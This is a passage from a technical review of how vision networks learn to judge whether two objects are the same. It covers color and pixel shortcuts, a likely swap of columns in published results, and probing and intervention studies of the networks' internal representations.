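The ViT trained from scratch judges pairs almost entirely by color. It answered "same" for 86% of pairs that matched only in color. It did so for 15% of pairs that matched only in shape, the same rate as for pairs with nothing in common, so a matching shape alone had no effect.

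The CLIP ViT trained on colored shapes seldom answered "same" when only color matched and almost never when only texture matched, but it did so 89% of the time when both matched. This fits none of the pure rules, but it is what one would expect from a network that adds up similarities and answers "same" above some cutoff, with shape counting for little. For pairs with matching color and texture, the rate was 59% after training on grayscale shapes and 2% after training on masked shapes.

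Each of the three properties can be switched from differing to matching in four situations, one for each combination of the other two. Averaging the four effects gives each network one score per property. A network that compared all three properties perfectly would score 25 for each, because switching one property to match would change its answer only when the other two already matched. The scores below are in percentage points and are calculated from the rates that Tartaglini and colleagues published.

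| Network | Training shapes | Color | Texture | Shape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, from scratch | colored | 76 | 6 | 0 |
| ViT, ImageNet | colored | 72 | 18 | 18 |
| ViT, CLIP | colored | 57 | 37 | 12 |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | colored | 31 | 22 | 6 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | colored | 34 | 6 | 47 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | colored | 48 | 18 | 28 |
| ViT, CLIP | masked | 30 | 19 | 43 |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | masked | 3 | 4 | 89 |

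Color had the largest effect in all three ViTs trained on colored shapes. But the ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining responded most to shape and hardly at all to texture; it classified 94% of pairs that differed only in texture as "same".

The two networks trained on masked shapes had seen only objects of the same gray, so their training didn't indicate whether a difference in color should matter. The CLIP ResNet-50 ignored such differences and classified 90% of pairs that match only in shape as "same", compared with only 4% for the CLIP ViT. Tartaglini and colleagues write that this ViT learns to compare shape only when its training images offer nothing else to compare. The edits support that, but they also show that the ViT added shape to its comparison while still counting differences in color and texture.

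### A probable mix-up in the masked results

The two experiments give conflicting results for the CLIP ViT trained on colored shapes. Masked objects all have the same color and texture, so a "different" pair differs only in shape. The network classifies 89% of such pairs as "same" when they are in color, so it should do badly on masked shapes, yet its published accuracy on them is 98.2%. Tartaglini and colleagues interpret this as a slight bias that appeared in the test with eight kinds of pair but not in the masked test.

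Another explanation is that the results for masked shapes and grayscale photographs were swapped. The tables list a CLIP ViT trained on grayscale photographs at 71.5% on new grayscale photographs and 100% on masked shapes. It would be very odd for a network to do so much worse on the kind of image it was trained on. All six combinations of architecture and pretraining show the same pattern to varying degrees. Likewise, every network trained on masked shapes scores higher on grayscale photographs than on masked shapes.

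The eight kinds of pair provide a check on the accuracy for masked shapes. That accuracy should be the average of how often the network answers "same" when every property matches and how often it answers "different" when only shape differs.

| Network trained on colored shapes | Expected on masked shapes | Listed for masked shapes | Listed for grayscale photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT, from scratch | 50.5% | 62.6% | 50.7% |
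| ViT, ImageNet | 59.0% | 99.3% | 55.8% |
| ViT, CLIP | 55.5% | 98.2% | 60.6% |
| ResNet-50, from scratch | 59.5% | 82.3% | 53.8% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 78.5% | 78.4% | 64.1% |
| ResNet-50, CLIP | 76.5% | 90.8% | 76.3% |

In all of the six rows except the one for the ResNet-50 with ImageNet pretraining, the figure listed for grayscale photographs is much closer to the expected one. If the columns were swapped, the ViT trained from scratch scored 50.7% on masked shapes, about what a model that compares only colors would get by answering "same" every time.

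The correction would matter more for the other networks. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude from the masked test that CLIP pretraining lets a ViT generalize almost perfectly between the three versions, and that a ResNet-50 trained from scratch has no bias toward color or texture. Both conclusions depend on the listed figures, and the results for the eight kinds of pair contradict them. The mix-up is inferred from the pattern of the numbers, but the results for the eight kinds of pair don't depend on that inference.

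### Why the labels allowed a color rule

The training images contain only the first and last of the eight kinds of pair, so the labels don't determine the answers for the other six. There are therefore 2⁶ = 64 rules with zero training error, including comparing only color.

What the network learns then depends on which rule is easiest to find. Color is probably easy for a ViT because a single 16-pixel patch from inside an object often shows it. The objects are 64 pixels wide, so the network has to combine many patches to get the outline.

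The same thing happens when networks classify single objects. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), small networks learned to name four shapes, but in training each shape usually came with its own texture. A small CNN reached 89.4% accuracy on images that kept this pairing. On images that broke it, accuracy was 5.6%, far below the 25% expected by chance, because 87.9% of the time the network named the shape that usually went with the texture. A small ViT did the same 93.7% of the time. When the CNN's training began with random textures, its accuracy on the conflicting images rose to 81.2%, so the architecture did not force it to rely on texture.

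Masking the training shapes similarly removes the color and texture rules. According to Tartaglini and colleagues, the CLIP ViT scored 56.0% on handwritten characters after training on colored shapes and 93.3% after training on masked ones. It can't have reached 93.3% by memorizing 16 silhouettes. On squiggles, however, it scored only 55.6% even after masked training.

Pretraining also influences which rule a network finds. Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that phrases such as "two of" in CLIP's captions might help a network separate "same" from "different", although CLIP's much larger and more varied image set could also be the reason. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) provides some support for the role of language. On images that combine the outline of one category with the texture of another, encoders trained with language guidance classified by outline more often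 than standard encoders did. That result concerns naming a single object and doesn't directly apply to comparing two. Among ViTs trained on colored shapes, shape had a slightly smaller effect with CLIP pretraining than with ImageNet pretraining.

Conflicting images also have a weakness. In *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*, Doshi, Fel and colleagues (2025) point out that a preference for shape over texture is relative, so it rises if a network merely gets worse at using texture. They built pairs of images from the same 16 square pieces, arranged, for example, as a wolf in one image and an elephant in the other. A network scores only if it recognizes both, which it can't do from the pieces alone. Training on images with altered textures greatly increased the preference for shape but hardly improved this score.

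The eight kinds of pair partly avoid the problem because they isolate the effect of each property. But they don't show which features a network uses to compare shapes. The CLIP ViT trained on masked shapes detected when two of the 16 outlines differed, but a few local features, such as a sharp corner, could be enough to tell them apart.

### Matching pixels

Because "same" objects in these images are exact copies, a network could also compare one small region in each object and ignore the rest.

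Tartaglini and colleagues deliberately encouraged pixel matching by training CLIP networks on squares of random noise, where "same" squares are identical and "different" squares are unrelated. They reasoned that a network forced to compare individual pixels should handle any pair of exact copies. The ViT reached 95.3% on new noise, 97.1% on colored shapes and 96.9% on photographs, but only 65.1% on characters and 50.3% on squiggles. The ResNet-50 scored 94.9% on noise but at most 61.2% on anything else.

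They propose that the networks learned to compare a small region, such as two adjacent pixels in one corner. This works for noise, because two unrelated squares almost never match even there. It also works for textured objects, but not for squiggles, which are mostly empty space. No one looked inside these networks to confirm this. Still, the result shows that a ViT can score 97% on photographs even if its training never required it to compare outlines.

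An especially simple way for a ViT to match pixels would be to check whether two of its input patches are identical. This works only if the patch grid cuts both copies in the same places, so one copy must lie a multiple of 16 pixels from the other both horizontally and vertically. With random placement, that happens in about one in 256 images.

Tartaglini and colleagues tested whether aligning objects with patches matters by training ImageNet-pretrained ViTs on photographs. In one condition, each object exactly filled a block of 4 × 4 patches. In the other, it could be placed anywhere. The ViT scored 100% on new photographs in both conditions. On colored shapes, it scored 85.6% after aligned training and 91.0% after unaligned training. A ViT with 32-pixel patches showed the same pattern, scoring 82.4% and 96.9%. These ViTs therefore didn't depend on identical input patches. They could still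 have compared a local property that changes little under a small shift, such as average color.

### Solid objects on a table

The rendered table scenes test pixel matching more broadly, since even the two objects in a "same" image don't match pixel for pixel. Tartaglini and colleagues made the scenes from 16 three-dimensional models that vary in shape, texture and color. They used 16 matching pairs and 16 different pairs, with each object appearing in two of the different pairs. Each pair appears in 32 images, with eight arrangements rendered from four cameras, for a total of 1,024 images. Objects can partly hide one another, and each is turned by a random angle around its vertical axis, which changes how 11 of the 16 look.

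The CLIP ViTs scored 80% to 90% no matter which of the four kinds of flat object they had trained on. ViTs pretrained on ImageNet generalized to some extent after training on colored shapes or photographs. None of the other networks, including the CLIP ResNets, generalized consistently.

The CLIP ViTs therefore didn't need identical pixels, but they could still have matched colors or textures, because a rubber duck stays yellow when it turns. The CLIP ViT trained on colored shapes also did well on these scenes, even though it had answered "same" for 89% of flat pairs with matching color and texture. Rendering all objects in the same gray, or painting different objects alike, would test whether any of these networks compare 3D shape. There are only 16 pairs of different objects, so a network that always calls one of them "same" loses about three points of accuracy.

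Tartaglini and colleagues suggest that the ResNets may have failed because they rely on pixel-level rules. That is possible, but the scenes also introduce shadows, perspective, textured backgrounds and hidden parts, so a network that fails on them may not recognize the objects. A second version rotated both objects by the same angle. Most networks did only slightly better, so rotation was probably not the main difficulty. The two objects still don't match pixel for pixel in this version, so it remains unclear why the ResNets failed.

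### Small differences in length and one added line

A network can also go wrong because it misses a difference that matters. In 2022, Puebla and Bowers tested for this on four new sets of images, using their most broadly trained networks (two ResNets and a relation network). They had trained these networks on both the same–different task and the position task, with all ten kinds of image.

- In the rectangles set, "different" rectangles differ only in width or only in height.
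- In the straight lines set, "different" lines have the same tilt but different lengths.
- In the connected squares set, each object is two squares joined at a corner, and "different" objects are joined at opposite corners.
- In the connected circles set, each object is a large and a small circle, one above the other, and "different" objects have them in the opposite order.

The sides and lines were 16 to 64 pixels long, and unequal ones differed by at least 4 pixels. All the networks judged position almost perfectly. On the same–different task, their AUC was between 0.7 and 0.8 on rectangles and at most 0.7 on the other three sets.

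Puebla and Bowers then examined the errors of the best network of each type. On familiar images, the probabilities the networks gave to "same" and "different" pairs hardly overlapped. On the new sets they overlapped a great deal, mainly because the networks gave many "different" pairs a high probability of being "same". Even the best cutoff for each set could not separate the two kinds of pairs. On rectangles, the probabilities for "different" pairs were spread over the whole range.

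The connected squares come closest to changing only one property. Puebla and Bowers made them by adding one horizontal line to the bent figures of the lines set, which the networks had trained on. In both sets, the rule is the same and "different" objects are mirror images. The networks separated "same" from "different" well on the bent figures, but with the extra line, the probabilities they gave for the two kinds of image overlapped heavily.

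The networks had therefore learned to tell mirror images of one figure apart, but this didn't carry over to a closely related one. Tartaglini and colleagues note that the lines set consists of a single figure, flipped and resized. Its two versions are easy to memorize, for example by a local feature such as which way an opening faces, and the added line closes those openings.

Some of the difficulty came from having both objects in one picture. Puebla and Bowers also trained twin networks, which process each object separately with the same weights and then compare the results. On connected squares, this raised the AUC from 0.7 or less to between 0.8 and 0.9. The twin networks were still not perfect across the four sets.

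The CLIP ViT that Tartaglini and colleagues trained on squiggles classified nearly every image in these sets as "same", but its internal scores show how sensitive it was to the differences. On rectangles, its average "same" score was 3.82 for matching pairs and 3.45 for different ones. The gap was larger for connected circles, at 4.0 and 3.2, and slightly reversed for connected squares, at 3.73 and 3.76. The network was therefore only weakly sensitive to the differences in size and, on average, not sensitive to the change of corner.

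In *Mind the Gap*, Kolner, Ortner and colleagues (2024) built a model that samples a series of small patches from the most conspicuous parts of an image and keeps track of where each one was. Without any pretraining, it averaged 89.6% accuracy on the 13 unfamiliar sets, compared with 71.2% for a ResNet. Its weakest sets were again straight lines and rectangles. The paper shows pairs from both sets that people might also struggle to tell apart. Low scores on these two sets partly reflect how small some of the differences are, and breaking down accuracy by the size of the difference would show how large this effect is.

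Puebla and Bowers concluded in 2022 that same–different relations were beyond the deep CNNs of the time. That conclusion was too broad, given what Gupta and colleagues later achieved by changing only the training algorithm. The errors on connected squares are still good evidence about what the networks in the 2022 study had learned.

### Object size, line width and spacing

Straight lines also test whether the networks use size as a shortcut. The lines differ only in length, so a network that answered "same" whenever two objects were equally large would do very well. The networks did poorly, so they weren't applying such a rule precisely. The rule would not have worked on the flat images that Tartaglini and colleagues used in training, because they scaled every object to 64 × 64 pixels.

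There is little other direct evidence on size, line width and spacing, because most studies change these properties along with others or train a new network for every setting.

Baker and colleagues gave each object one of ten sizes at random, so the two objects in a "same" pair often differed in size. AlexNet therefore can't have relied on matching sizes to succeed on the outlines it had trained on. Baker and colleagues suggest that it used local features such as the direction in which the outline curves. Rectangles have few such features, which may be why AlexNet classified all rectangle pairs as "same".

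The absolute size of the objects seems to have little effect on the CLIP ViT's accuracy. The model was trained on squiggles of one fixed size, yet it did almost perfectly on most of the original sets from Puebla and Bowers, where sizes vary widely. Other properties changed in those sets too, but the model's success shows that none of the changes, including size, made it fail there. In PSVRT, Ricci and colleagues found that larger items did not make the task harder for CNNs, although they trained and tested each network on items of a single size.

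Line width has had one fairly direct test. Puebla and Bowers generated the wider-line polygons exactly like the irregular ones, apart from one extra pixel of width. Their ResNet-50 had a lower AUC on the wider lines, which suggests that its features depended on thin lines. A ResNet-152 did significantly better on the wider lines. The CLIP ViT, which had trained on lines three pixels wide, did well on both sets, so not all networks have this weakness.

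No published experiment appears to vary only the distance between two objects shown to a trained same–different network. In PSVRT, distance and the number of possible arrangements increased together. Moving the same two objects closer together or farther apart, with everything else fixed, would be an easy way to test the effect of distance alone.

### Training on chosen properties

A preference for color could mean that the network can compare shapes but color is easier, or that it can hardly compare shapes at all. Kellman, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Same-Different Relations of Visual Properties*, investigated this by varying which properties were relevant in training. They used a twin network made of two copies of AlexNet pretrained on ImageNet. In each of three conditions, two of the three properties (color, texture and shape) were relevant, meaning that "same" pairs could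 match in either one, and the third was irrelevant.

The network learned best when color and texture mattered and shape didn't. People showed the opposite pattern over 256 trials and did worst in that condition. Labels that made shape relevant weren't enough to make the network good at comparing shapes. Trouble finding the objects can't explain this, because a twin network receives each one separately. This suggests that at least some networks favor color and texture partly because they compare shapes poorly.

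Kellman and colleagues then introduced new colors, textures and shapes. People were about 80% accurate, slightly better than at the end of training. The network reached 62% at best, after training on color and texture, and no more than 55% in any other test. So even where it learned best, it mostly learned about particular colors and textures. The ViT that Tartaglini and colleagues trained from scratch learned a more general color rule, since it scored 73.8% on photographs after training on colored shapes.

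The twin design probably did not cause the failure. Puebla and Bowers built a twin network from ResNet-50 and trained it on randomly generated polygons, and it fell short only on arrows, lines and scrambled shapes. Random polygons rarely repeat, so a network can't easily memorize them as it can a small set of colors, textures and shapes.

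## Probes and interventions on internal representations

Image edits leave open how a network arrives at its answer, so researchers also examine its internal activations.

### What a linear probe can show

A linear probe multiplies each number in a network's internal description of an image by a learned weight, adds the results and compares the sum with a cutoff. Tartaglini and colleagues trained such probes on the features of CLIP networks that had no same–different training. The table gives the probes' accuracy on new images of the kind the probes were trained on, and their average accuracy on the other three kinds.

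| Probe's training images | ViT, same kind | ViT, other kinds | ResNet-50, same kind | ResNet-50, other kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squiggles | 81.9% | 53.2% | 62.4% | 50.0% |
| Characters | 94.4% | 53.9% | 72.7% | 49.9% |
| Shapes | 99.9% | 63.5% | 85.6% | 50.1% |
| Photographs | 100% | 56.9% | 85.6% | 50.8% |

A linear probe is too simple to compare two objects by itself. To see how little it could do, suppose the features were just the sum of one description for each object. The probe would then compute a number for each object, *u* and *v*, and check whether *u* + *v* exceeds a cutoff *t*. Let *q* be the probability that one object's number exceeds *t*/2.

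- For a "same" pair, the total is 2*u*, which exceeds *t* with probability *q*.
- For a "different" pair, the total exceeds *t* if both numbers are above *t*/2 and doesn't if neither is. Its probability of exceeding *t* therefore lies between *q*² and 1 − (1 − *q*)².

These two probabilities differ by at most *q*(1 − *q*), which is never more than 1/4, so the probe's accuracy can't exceed 62.5%. The ViT probes scored far higher. CLIP's features must therefore already contain something that depends on the pair and not just on each object separately. The ResNet-50's 62.4% on squiggles is below the limit, so it isn't evidence of this.

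The probes may be detecting something other than a relation between objects, such as the number of colors or textures in an image. That feature would work well for shapes and photographs, since two different objects usually have more colors or textures between them than two identical ones. A probe that detected whether two outlines match should also work on characters after being trained on squiggles, but the squiggle probe scored only 51.1% on characters. Tartaglini and colleagues conclude that such probes pick up some other signal. A badly placed cutoff between "same" and "different" could explain part of the failure.

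An untuned CLIP network also does not classify images as same or different, so there is no behavior for this information to influence. The squiggle probe's score of 53.2% did not predict how well the ViT would generalize after the whole network was fine-tuned on squiggles.

### Images designed for interventions

Lepori and colleagues designed their images to let them alter a network's state one object at a time. Each object has one of 16 shapes and one of 16 colors, which gives 256 possible objects, and two objects are "same" only if they match in both. The training set has 6,400 images, half of them "same". Each pixel's color varies randomly around a typical value, so two objects of the same color never match pixel for pixel, and the task can't be solved by comparing single pixels.

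Each object lies entirely within four patches of a ViT with 16-pixel patches, or one patch of a ViT with 32-pixel patches, though its position inside that area varies. The experimenters therefore know which patches contain each object, which would be much harder to arrange in ordinary photographs.

Comparing only colors gives the right answer for most of these images, but not all, because some "different" pairs share a color. Only 15 of an object's 255 possible partners share its color, so if the pairs are an even sample of all possible ones, a network that compared only colors would score about 97%. The CLIP ViT scored 99.3% on new images after fine-tuning. Because these scores are close, accuracy alone is a weak test of whether a network also compares shapes, and interventions on shape are a much stronger one.

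### Attention within and between objects

Each of the ViT's 12 layers has 12 attention heads, which move information between patches in different patterns. Lepori and colleagues scored every head on 1,000 images by how much of the attention from an object's patches goes to patches outside that object. In the CLIP ViT, most heads in the first half of the network attend within one object. Within-object attention peaks at layer 3 (counting from 0), and attention between the two objects peaks at layer 6. After that, the objects' patches attend mostly to the background, which the network may be using for storage.

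For one image, an attention head in layer 1 compared patches from left to right within each object. A head in layer 5 connected all four patches within an object, and a head in layer 6 connected the patches of one object with those of the other. Lepori and colleagues call the two phases a perceptual stage, which builds a description of each object, and a relational stage, which compares the descriptions.

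Attention patterns show where information can flow but not what that information is, so a network that compared only color could have the same two stages. Having these stages doesn't guarantee good generalization either. A ViT pretrained with DINOv2, a method that learns from images without labels or captions, showed similar stages on rendered table scenes, but its accuracy there was 48.0%, no better than guessing.

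### Swapping a color inside the network

Lepori and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find out what the network's object representations contain. The method starts from a hypothesis about the algorithm, in this case that the network extracts each object's color and shape, compares the colors and shapes separately, and answers "same" only if both match. If the hypothesis is right, part of the network's representation of an object should encode its color, and it should be possible to change that part without changing the represented shape.

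The state of each patch is a list of 768 numbers that every layer updates. Color may not sit in any particular few of them, so the search looks for directions, which are weighted combinations of all 768. Swapping the content of a single direction *v* of length 1 means computing

*h*(new) = *h*(base) + (*v* · *h*(source) − *v* · *h*(base)) *v*,

where *h*(base) is the state to change and *h*(source) is the state that supplies the new content. Everything at right angles to *v* stays as it was. Several such directions together form a subspace.

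One published example has an orange object and a brown object of the same shape, and the correct answer is "different".

1. Pick a source image that also contains a brown object and whose correct answer is also "different".
2. Run the network on the source image up to a chosen layer, and record what the brown object's patches hold in a candidate color subspace.
3. Run the network on the original image up to the same layer. Overwrite the orange object's content in that subspace with the recorded content and leave everything else alone.
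4. Let the remaining layers finish. If the subspace holds color and the network relies on it, the network should now treat both objects as brown and answer "same".
5. Repeat this for many pairs of images, adjusting the subspace by gradient descent to make the expected answer more likely. Then test the final subspace on new pairs.

The source image must also be a "different" image, because otherwise the swap might copy an already computed answer of "same" instead of a color. For the same reason, the search uses two "same" images when the goal is to turn "same" into "different". Lepori and colleagues also shuffled the source object's four patches during the search, so that a swap could succeed reliably only if every patch encoded the whole object's color. They ran a separate search for each property and each layer.

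In the early layers of the CLIP ViT, swapping either color or shape information changed the network's answer as intended. The network therefore stores the two properties separately and uses both, rather than matching color alone. From layer 5 onward, swaps did no better than chance, so the network no longer relied on the color and shape information in the objects' own patches. Attention between the objects peaks slightly later, at layer 6, but it rises steadily before that, so the comparison may begin before the peak.

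### Can the search find something the network doesn't use?

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed how such a search can select a subspace that plays no part in the network's normal computation. A state with two numbers is enough to illustrate this.

Suppose the first number is −1 for orange objects and +1 for brown ones, but no later layer uses it. The second is 0 for both colors, although the network would output "same" if it rose to 1. Neither number explains how the network normally compares colors. A swap along the diagonal direction *v* = (1, 1)/√2 replaces the component of an orange object with state (−1, 0) with that of a brown object with state (1, 0). The formula gives the orange object a new state of (0, 1). Because the second number is now 1, the output changes, and the swap seems to have transferred a color that the network uses.

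Makelov and colleagues found such cases in the hidden units of individual layers in language models. They argue that swaps in the running state passed from layer to layer are less prone to the problem. Lepori and colleagues therefore intervened on that state, which reduces the risk but does not eliminate it.

As a control, they also copied from the wrong object in the source image. This could still have worked if the relevant information were spread over the whole image, but it never did better than chance, so the content must come from the right object. The control doesn't rule out a dormant pathway like the one in the example, which also needs a brown source object to work.

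The search's failure in later layers is also weak evidence that its results are reliable, because even a search prone to false positives would find nothing there if the objects' patches no longer affect the answer. Tracing how later attention heads read the color and shape subspaces would provide stronger evidence, but Lepori and colleagues leave this to future work.

### Colors and shapes that no object has

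A network could store color and shape separately and still have memorized which of the 16 colors match. To test this, Lepori and colleagues replaced the contents of the color or shape subspace with values that no object in the images produces. They gave the same new values to both objects in a pair that differed in that property and checked whether the network's answer changed to "same". They also gave different new values to the two objects in a matching pair and checked whether the answer changed to "different".

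| New content | How they made it | Result in the CLIP ViT |
|---|---|---|
| Added | sum of the contents of two real objects | worked best |
| Interpolated | average of the contents of two real objects | worked partly |
| Sampled | each number drawn separately from its usual range | limited success |
| Random | each number drawn from a standard bell curve | failed |

All four did best at layers 2 and 3, near the end of the perceptual stage. The success with sums is hard to explain by a stored list of matching colors, since the network had never processed those sums. The comparison works on a range of new values around the familiar ones but not on arbitrary vectors, so Lepori and colleagues call the operation "somewhat abstract".

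Sums may work better than averages partly because they lie farther apart. If the contents of different objects vary independently, two different sums are about 1.4 times as far apart as two real contents, while two different averages are only about 0.7 times as far apart. A network that answers "same" whenever two contents are similar enough would then mistake some pairs of different averages for matches. Measuring success rates separately for the "same" and "different" cases would test this explanation.

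The methods also differ for ViTs with four patches per object. Summing and averaging gave each patch its own vector, whereas the sampled and random methods put the same vector into all four. Real objects may not have such uniform states, so this could have contributed to the failures. The uniformity is unlikely to be the main cause, because a CLIP ViT with one patch per object gave broadly similar results.

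Most of the other networks gave results similar to CLIP's on this test, even though they did worse on the task itself, so the test does not separate good networks from weak ones.

### Directions for "same" and "different"

With two objects, the network can answer directly from the comparison, but the two-level task has two pairs of objects and requires an intermediate judgment about each pair. The CLIP ViT scored 98.3% on this task. Lepori and colleagues trained a probe at every layer to read the judgment about one pair from the states of that pair's patches. The probes were close to perfect from about layer 5 to the end of the network.

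Such a probe provides one direction for "same" and one for "different". The next test added the "different" direction to the patches of a matching pair to see whether the network classified the pair as different. This worked reliably at layer 5, but the success rate fell steeply in later layers. Adding the "same" direction to a pair that already matched had little effect at any layer.

Suppose the layer 5 intervention changes the network's judgment of one pair from "same" to "different". The final answer should then change from "same" to "different" if the other pair is "same", and from "different" to "same" if the other pair is "different". A direction that only pushed the final answer one way could not do both. Because the same direction also works for pairs of many colors and shapes, it comes close to a relational representation as defined at the start.

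### Information that remains but does nothing

Probes decode "same" and "different" from a pair's patches equally well from layer 5 to layer 11, but the interventions suggest that this information affects the network's output mainly at layer 5 and that the copy left in those patches afterward has little effect. The information may have moved to other patches by then. That would fit the order of the attention peaks in this network, where attention within a pair peaks at layer 5 and attention between the two pairs peaks later.

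A failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one because it has several possible explanations. A probe finds a direction that separates the two cases, but later layers may use a different one. The added vector might also be too small to have much effect on later layers.

Information can also affect a network's answer in layers where probes recover it poorly. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a ViT that counts up to ten squares and rectangles. They took the network's representation of one object in a two-object image and copied it into the network's representation of an image containing only that object. In the middle layers, this changed the answer from 1 to 2, although probes recovered the count from object patches poorly there. In the final layers, probes recovered the count with over 90% accuracy, but copying the same patches no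 longer changed the answer.

The results were different again at the network's summary token, an extra position from which it reads its final answer. Probes could read the count there from the middle layers onward, but copying it changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang checked 20 pairs of images and found the same general pattern. For same–different networks, this means a failed probe doesn't prove that a layer plays no part in the comparison.

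### What the weaker networks look like inside

Lepori and colleagues compared six ViTs. DINO is the predecessor of DINOv2, and MAE pretraining trains a network to fill in hidden parts of an image. The accuracy figures are for networks fine-tuned on all 256 objects.

| Pretraining | Pretraining images | Clear shift from within-object to between-object attention | Two objects | Four objects | Table scenes |
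|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 400 million | yes | 99.3% | 98.3% | 93.9% |
| DINOv2 | 142 million | yes | 99.5% | 98.2% | 48.0% |
| ImageNet | 14.2 million | loosely | 97.5% | 89.3% | 53.0% |
| MAE | 1.28 million | no | 98.0% | 93.4% | 52.4% |
| DINO | 1.28 million | no | 95.6% | 87.7% | 50.9% |
| None | none | no | 80.5% | 50.1% | 49.9% |

The ViT trained from scratch had almost no heads whose attention stayed within an object. In DINO and MAE, within-object heads and heads that attend elsewhere were mixed throughout the network. Color and shape were also harder to change independently in the other four networks than in CLIP and DINOv2, so changing an object's color in those four probably also disturbs what they encode about its shape.

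Adding the "same" or "different" direction worked much less well in the ImageNet, MAE and DINO networks. For ImageNet and DINO, halving or doubling the added vector made little difference. These networks probably have no single direction for each relation that works for all objects. MAE still got 93.4% of the four-object images right, so a network can do well on familiar images without such a direction, though it is unknown how.

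To relate internal structure to generalization, Lepori and colleagues fine-tuned all six networks again on only 32 of the 256 objects, so that each shape came in just two colors. They measured independence by how often swaps of color and of shape succeeded at the best layer. Greater independence went with higher accuracy on familiar objects, on new combinations of the familiar shapes and colors, and on entirely new shapes and colors.

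The trend is based on only six networks for two objects and five for four, because the ViT trained from scratch never learned the four-object task. With two objects, the five pretrained networks scored between 94.7% and 98.5% on new combinations, while the network trained from scratch scored 76.0%. A network that matched only colors would again score about 97%, so small differences among the pretrained networks are little evidence of whether they compare shapes.

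The measure of independence also depends partly on ordinary accuracy. A swap counts as a success only if the network gives the right answer for the altered state, and a network that misjudges many unaltered pairs will often misjudge altered ones too. Lepori and colleagues note that the swaps used some combinations missing from the fine-tuning images, so a link between the measure and accuracy on new combinations is less surprising. Larger pretraining sets may also improve independence and generalization separately. A more direct test is to train networks with losses that encourage either independence or the two stages.

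In *Unraveling the Geometry of Visual Relational Reasoning*, Shang, Kreiman and Sompolinsky (2025) found a more precise link between internal representations and errors in a related task. They trained networks on 35 rules about rows of three pictures, such as "constant shape", and then tested whether, for five new rules, a row's representation was closer to that of another row with the same rule than to that of a row with a different rule. Four features of the two rules' groups of representations accurately predicted the error rate: the distance between the groups' centers, their relative spread, the number of directions in which they spread, and the extent to which that spread lies along the line between the centers.

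Part of that success follows from how Shang and colleagues defined an error. Their test compares distances between representations, so the geometry of those representations should predict the result. They did not alter the representations to see whether a network's own classifications changed, so the finding is about how well the representations separate the rules, not which parts of the network use those rules.

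### Ablation

No published study appears to have disabled parts of a network trained to classify same–different images and measured the effect on its answers. Lepori and colleagues replace or shift the content of an internal state, which is more specific than removing it, but their interventions don't show which attention heads the comparison depends on.

Some papers, such as *Slot Abstractors* (2024), use "ablation" to mean leaving a component out of a model's design. Removing the model's slot attention, or replacing its relational attention with standard attention, significantly lowered performance on a group of tasks that includes same–different. Such results show which components improve performance, but a trained model may still use those components in unexpected ways.

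The closest evidence comes from Minegishi and colleagues, who silenced attention heads in Gemma-4-26B while it chose between a picture that shared the samples' pattern and one that shared their objects. The pattern depends on which objects within a picture match in color and size, so the task involves sameness, but the model never has to classify a pair as "same" or "different".

| Heads silenced | Chose the pattern, direct answer | Chose the pattern, after written reasoning |
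|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| The strongest one | 86.7% | 100% |
| The three strongest | 50.0% | 100% |

Each figure comes from 60 answers. The three heads are necessary for direct answers on these trials, but their role is less clear. Two of them are in layer 28 of a 30-layer model, and the researchers found them by copying activations at the position where the model produces its answer. They may carry a finished choice to the output without taking part in the comparison.

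The drop to exactly 50% also needs careful interpretation. Every trial appeared twice with the two candidate pictures in opposite positions, so a model that always names the first picture scores 50%. Minegishi and colleagues describe two competing circuits, one for objects and one for relations. If silencing the relational heads had just let the object circuit determine the answer, the model should have chosen the picture with the old objects and scored well below 50%. Instead, the model seems to have been left with no consistent preference.

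On ARC-AGI-1, a set of colored-grid puzzles, silencing the same three heads lowered accuracy more than silencing three random ones. Silencing a larger Gemma model's own three strongest heads had the same effect. These heads therefore affect performance on more than the original pictures, although the puzzles involve many relations besides sameness.

Minegishi and colleagues compared a model's internal states at each layer for the four pictures in a trial, and the results fit a shift from objects to relations. In the 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, the states grouped pictures by their objects at first, then began to group them by pattern about 30% of the way through the network. In the smallest version, with 0.8 billion parameters, the states never shifted to grouping by pattern, and the model's choices were at chance. The shift in the larger model resembles the two stages in the CLIP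 ViT, but similarity between states is not evidence that the model uses them.

The original pictures also allowed a shortcut, because the samples and the candidate with the right pattern each contained one kind of shape, while the other candidate mixed several. A model could therefore choose correctly by picking the candidate with only one kind of shape. Minegishi and colleagues removed this cue and retested six models. The models' rates of choosing the right pattern changed by less than two percentage points, so the cue is unlikely to explain their choices.

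### Vision-language models

No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to examine what happens inside a general vision-language model when it judges whether two objects in an image match. Several studies examine other relations, and their results raise similar problems of interpretation.

Geetha, Rakhmasari and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Relational Reasoning in VLMs*, asked Qwen3-VL-4B about the number, shapes, colors and positions of simple figures, and about arrows between them, then trained probes on the model's attention patterns. The model answered 92.1% of questions about an arrow's direction correctly, but probes for direction stayed close to chance. Its accuracy was only 51.2% on questions about which objects an arrow connects, although the connections could be decoded comparatively well with probes. The probes used patterns averaged over all 32 heads in a layer, which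 could easily hide information present in only a few of them.

Geetha and colleagues also removed one figure or arrow from each image and asked the questions again. Accuracy on counting fell from 96.7% to 74.1%, but accuracy on color hardly changed. They take the nearly unchanged scores as a sign that the model answers without using the image. That doesn't follow if the correct answers changed along with the images, because a model that uses the image would also keep its accuracy. Their conclusion that such models lack true visual understanding goes well beyond what this test of one small model can support.

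Interventions on spatial relations are more informative. *Multimodal Function Vectors for Visual Relations* (2025) reports that a small group of attention heads in the middle layers has most of the influence on relations such as "above". In *Grounding Isn't Knowing* (2026), researchers silenced more and more heads. Accuracy on spatial relations fell most when they silenced the heads most important for relations, but it also fell sharply when they silenced those that help locate objects. A same–different ablation would face the same difficulty, since silencing a head that describes objects could reduce accuracy as much as silencing one that compares them.

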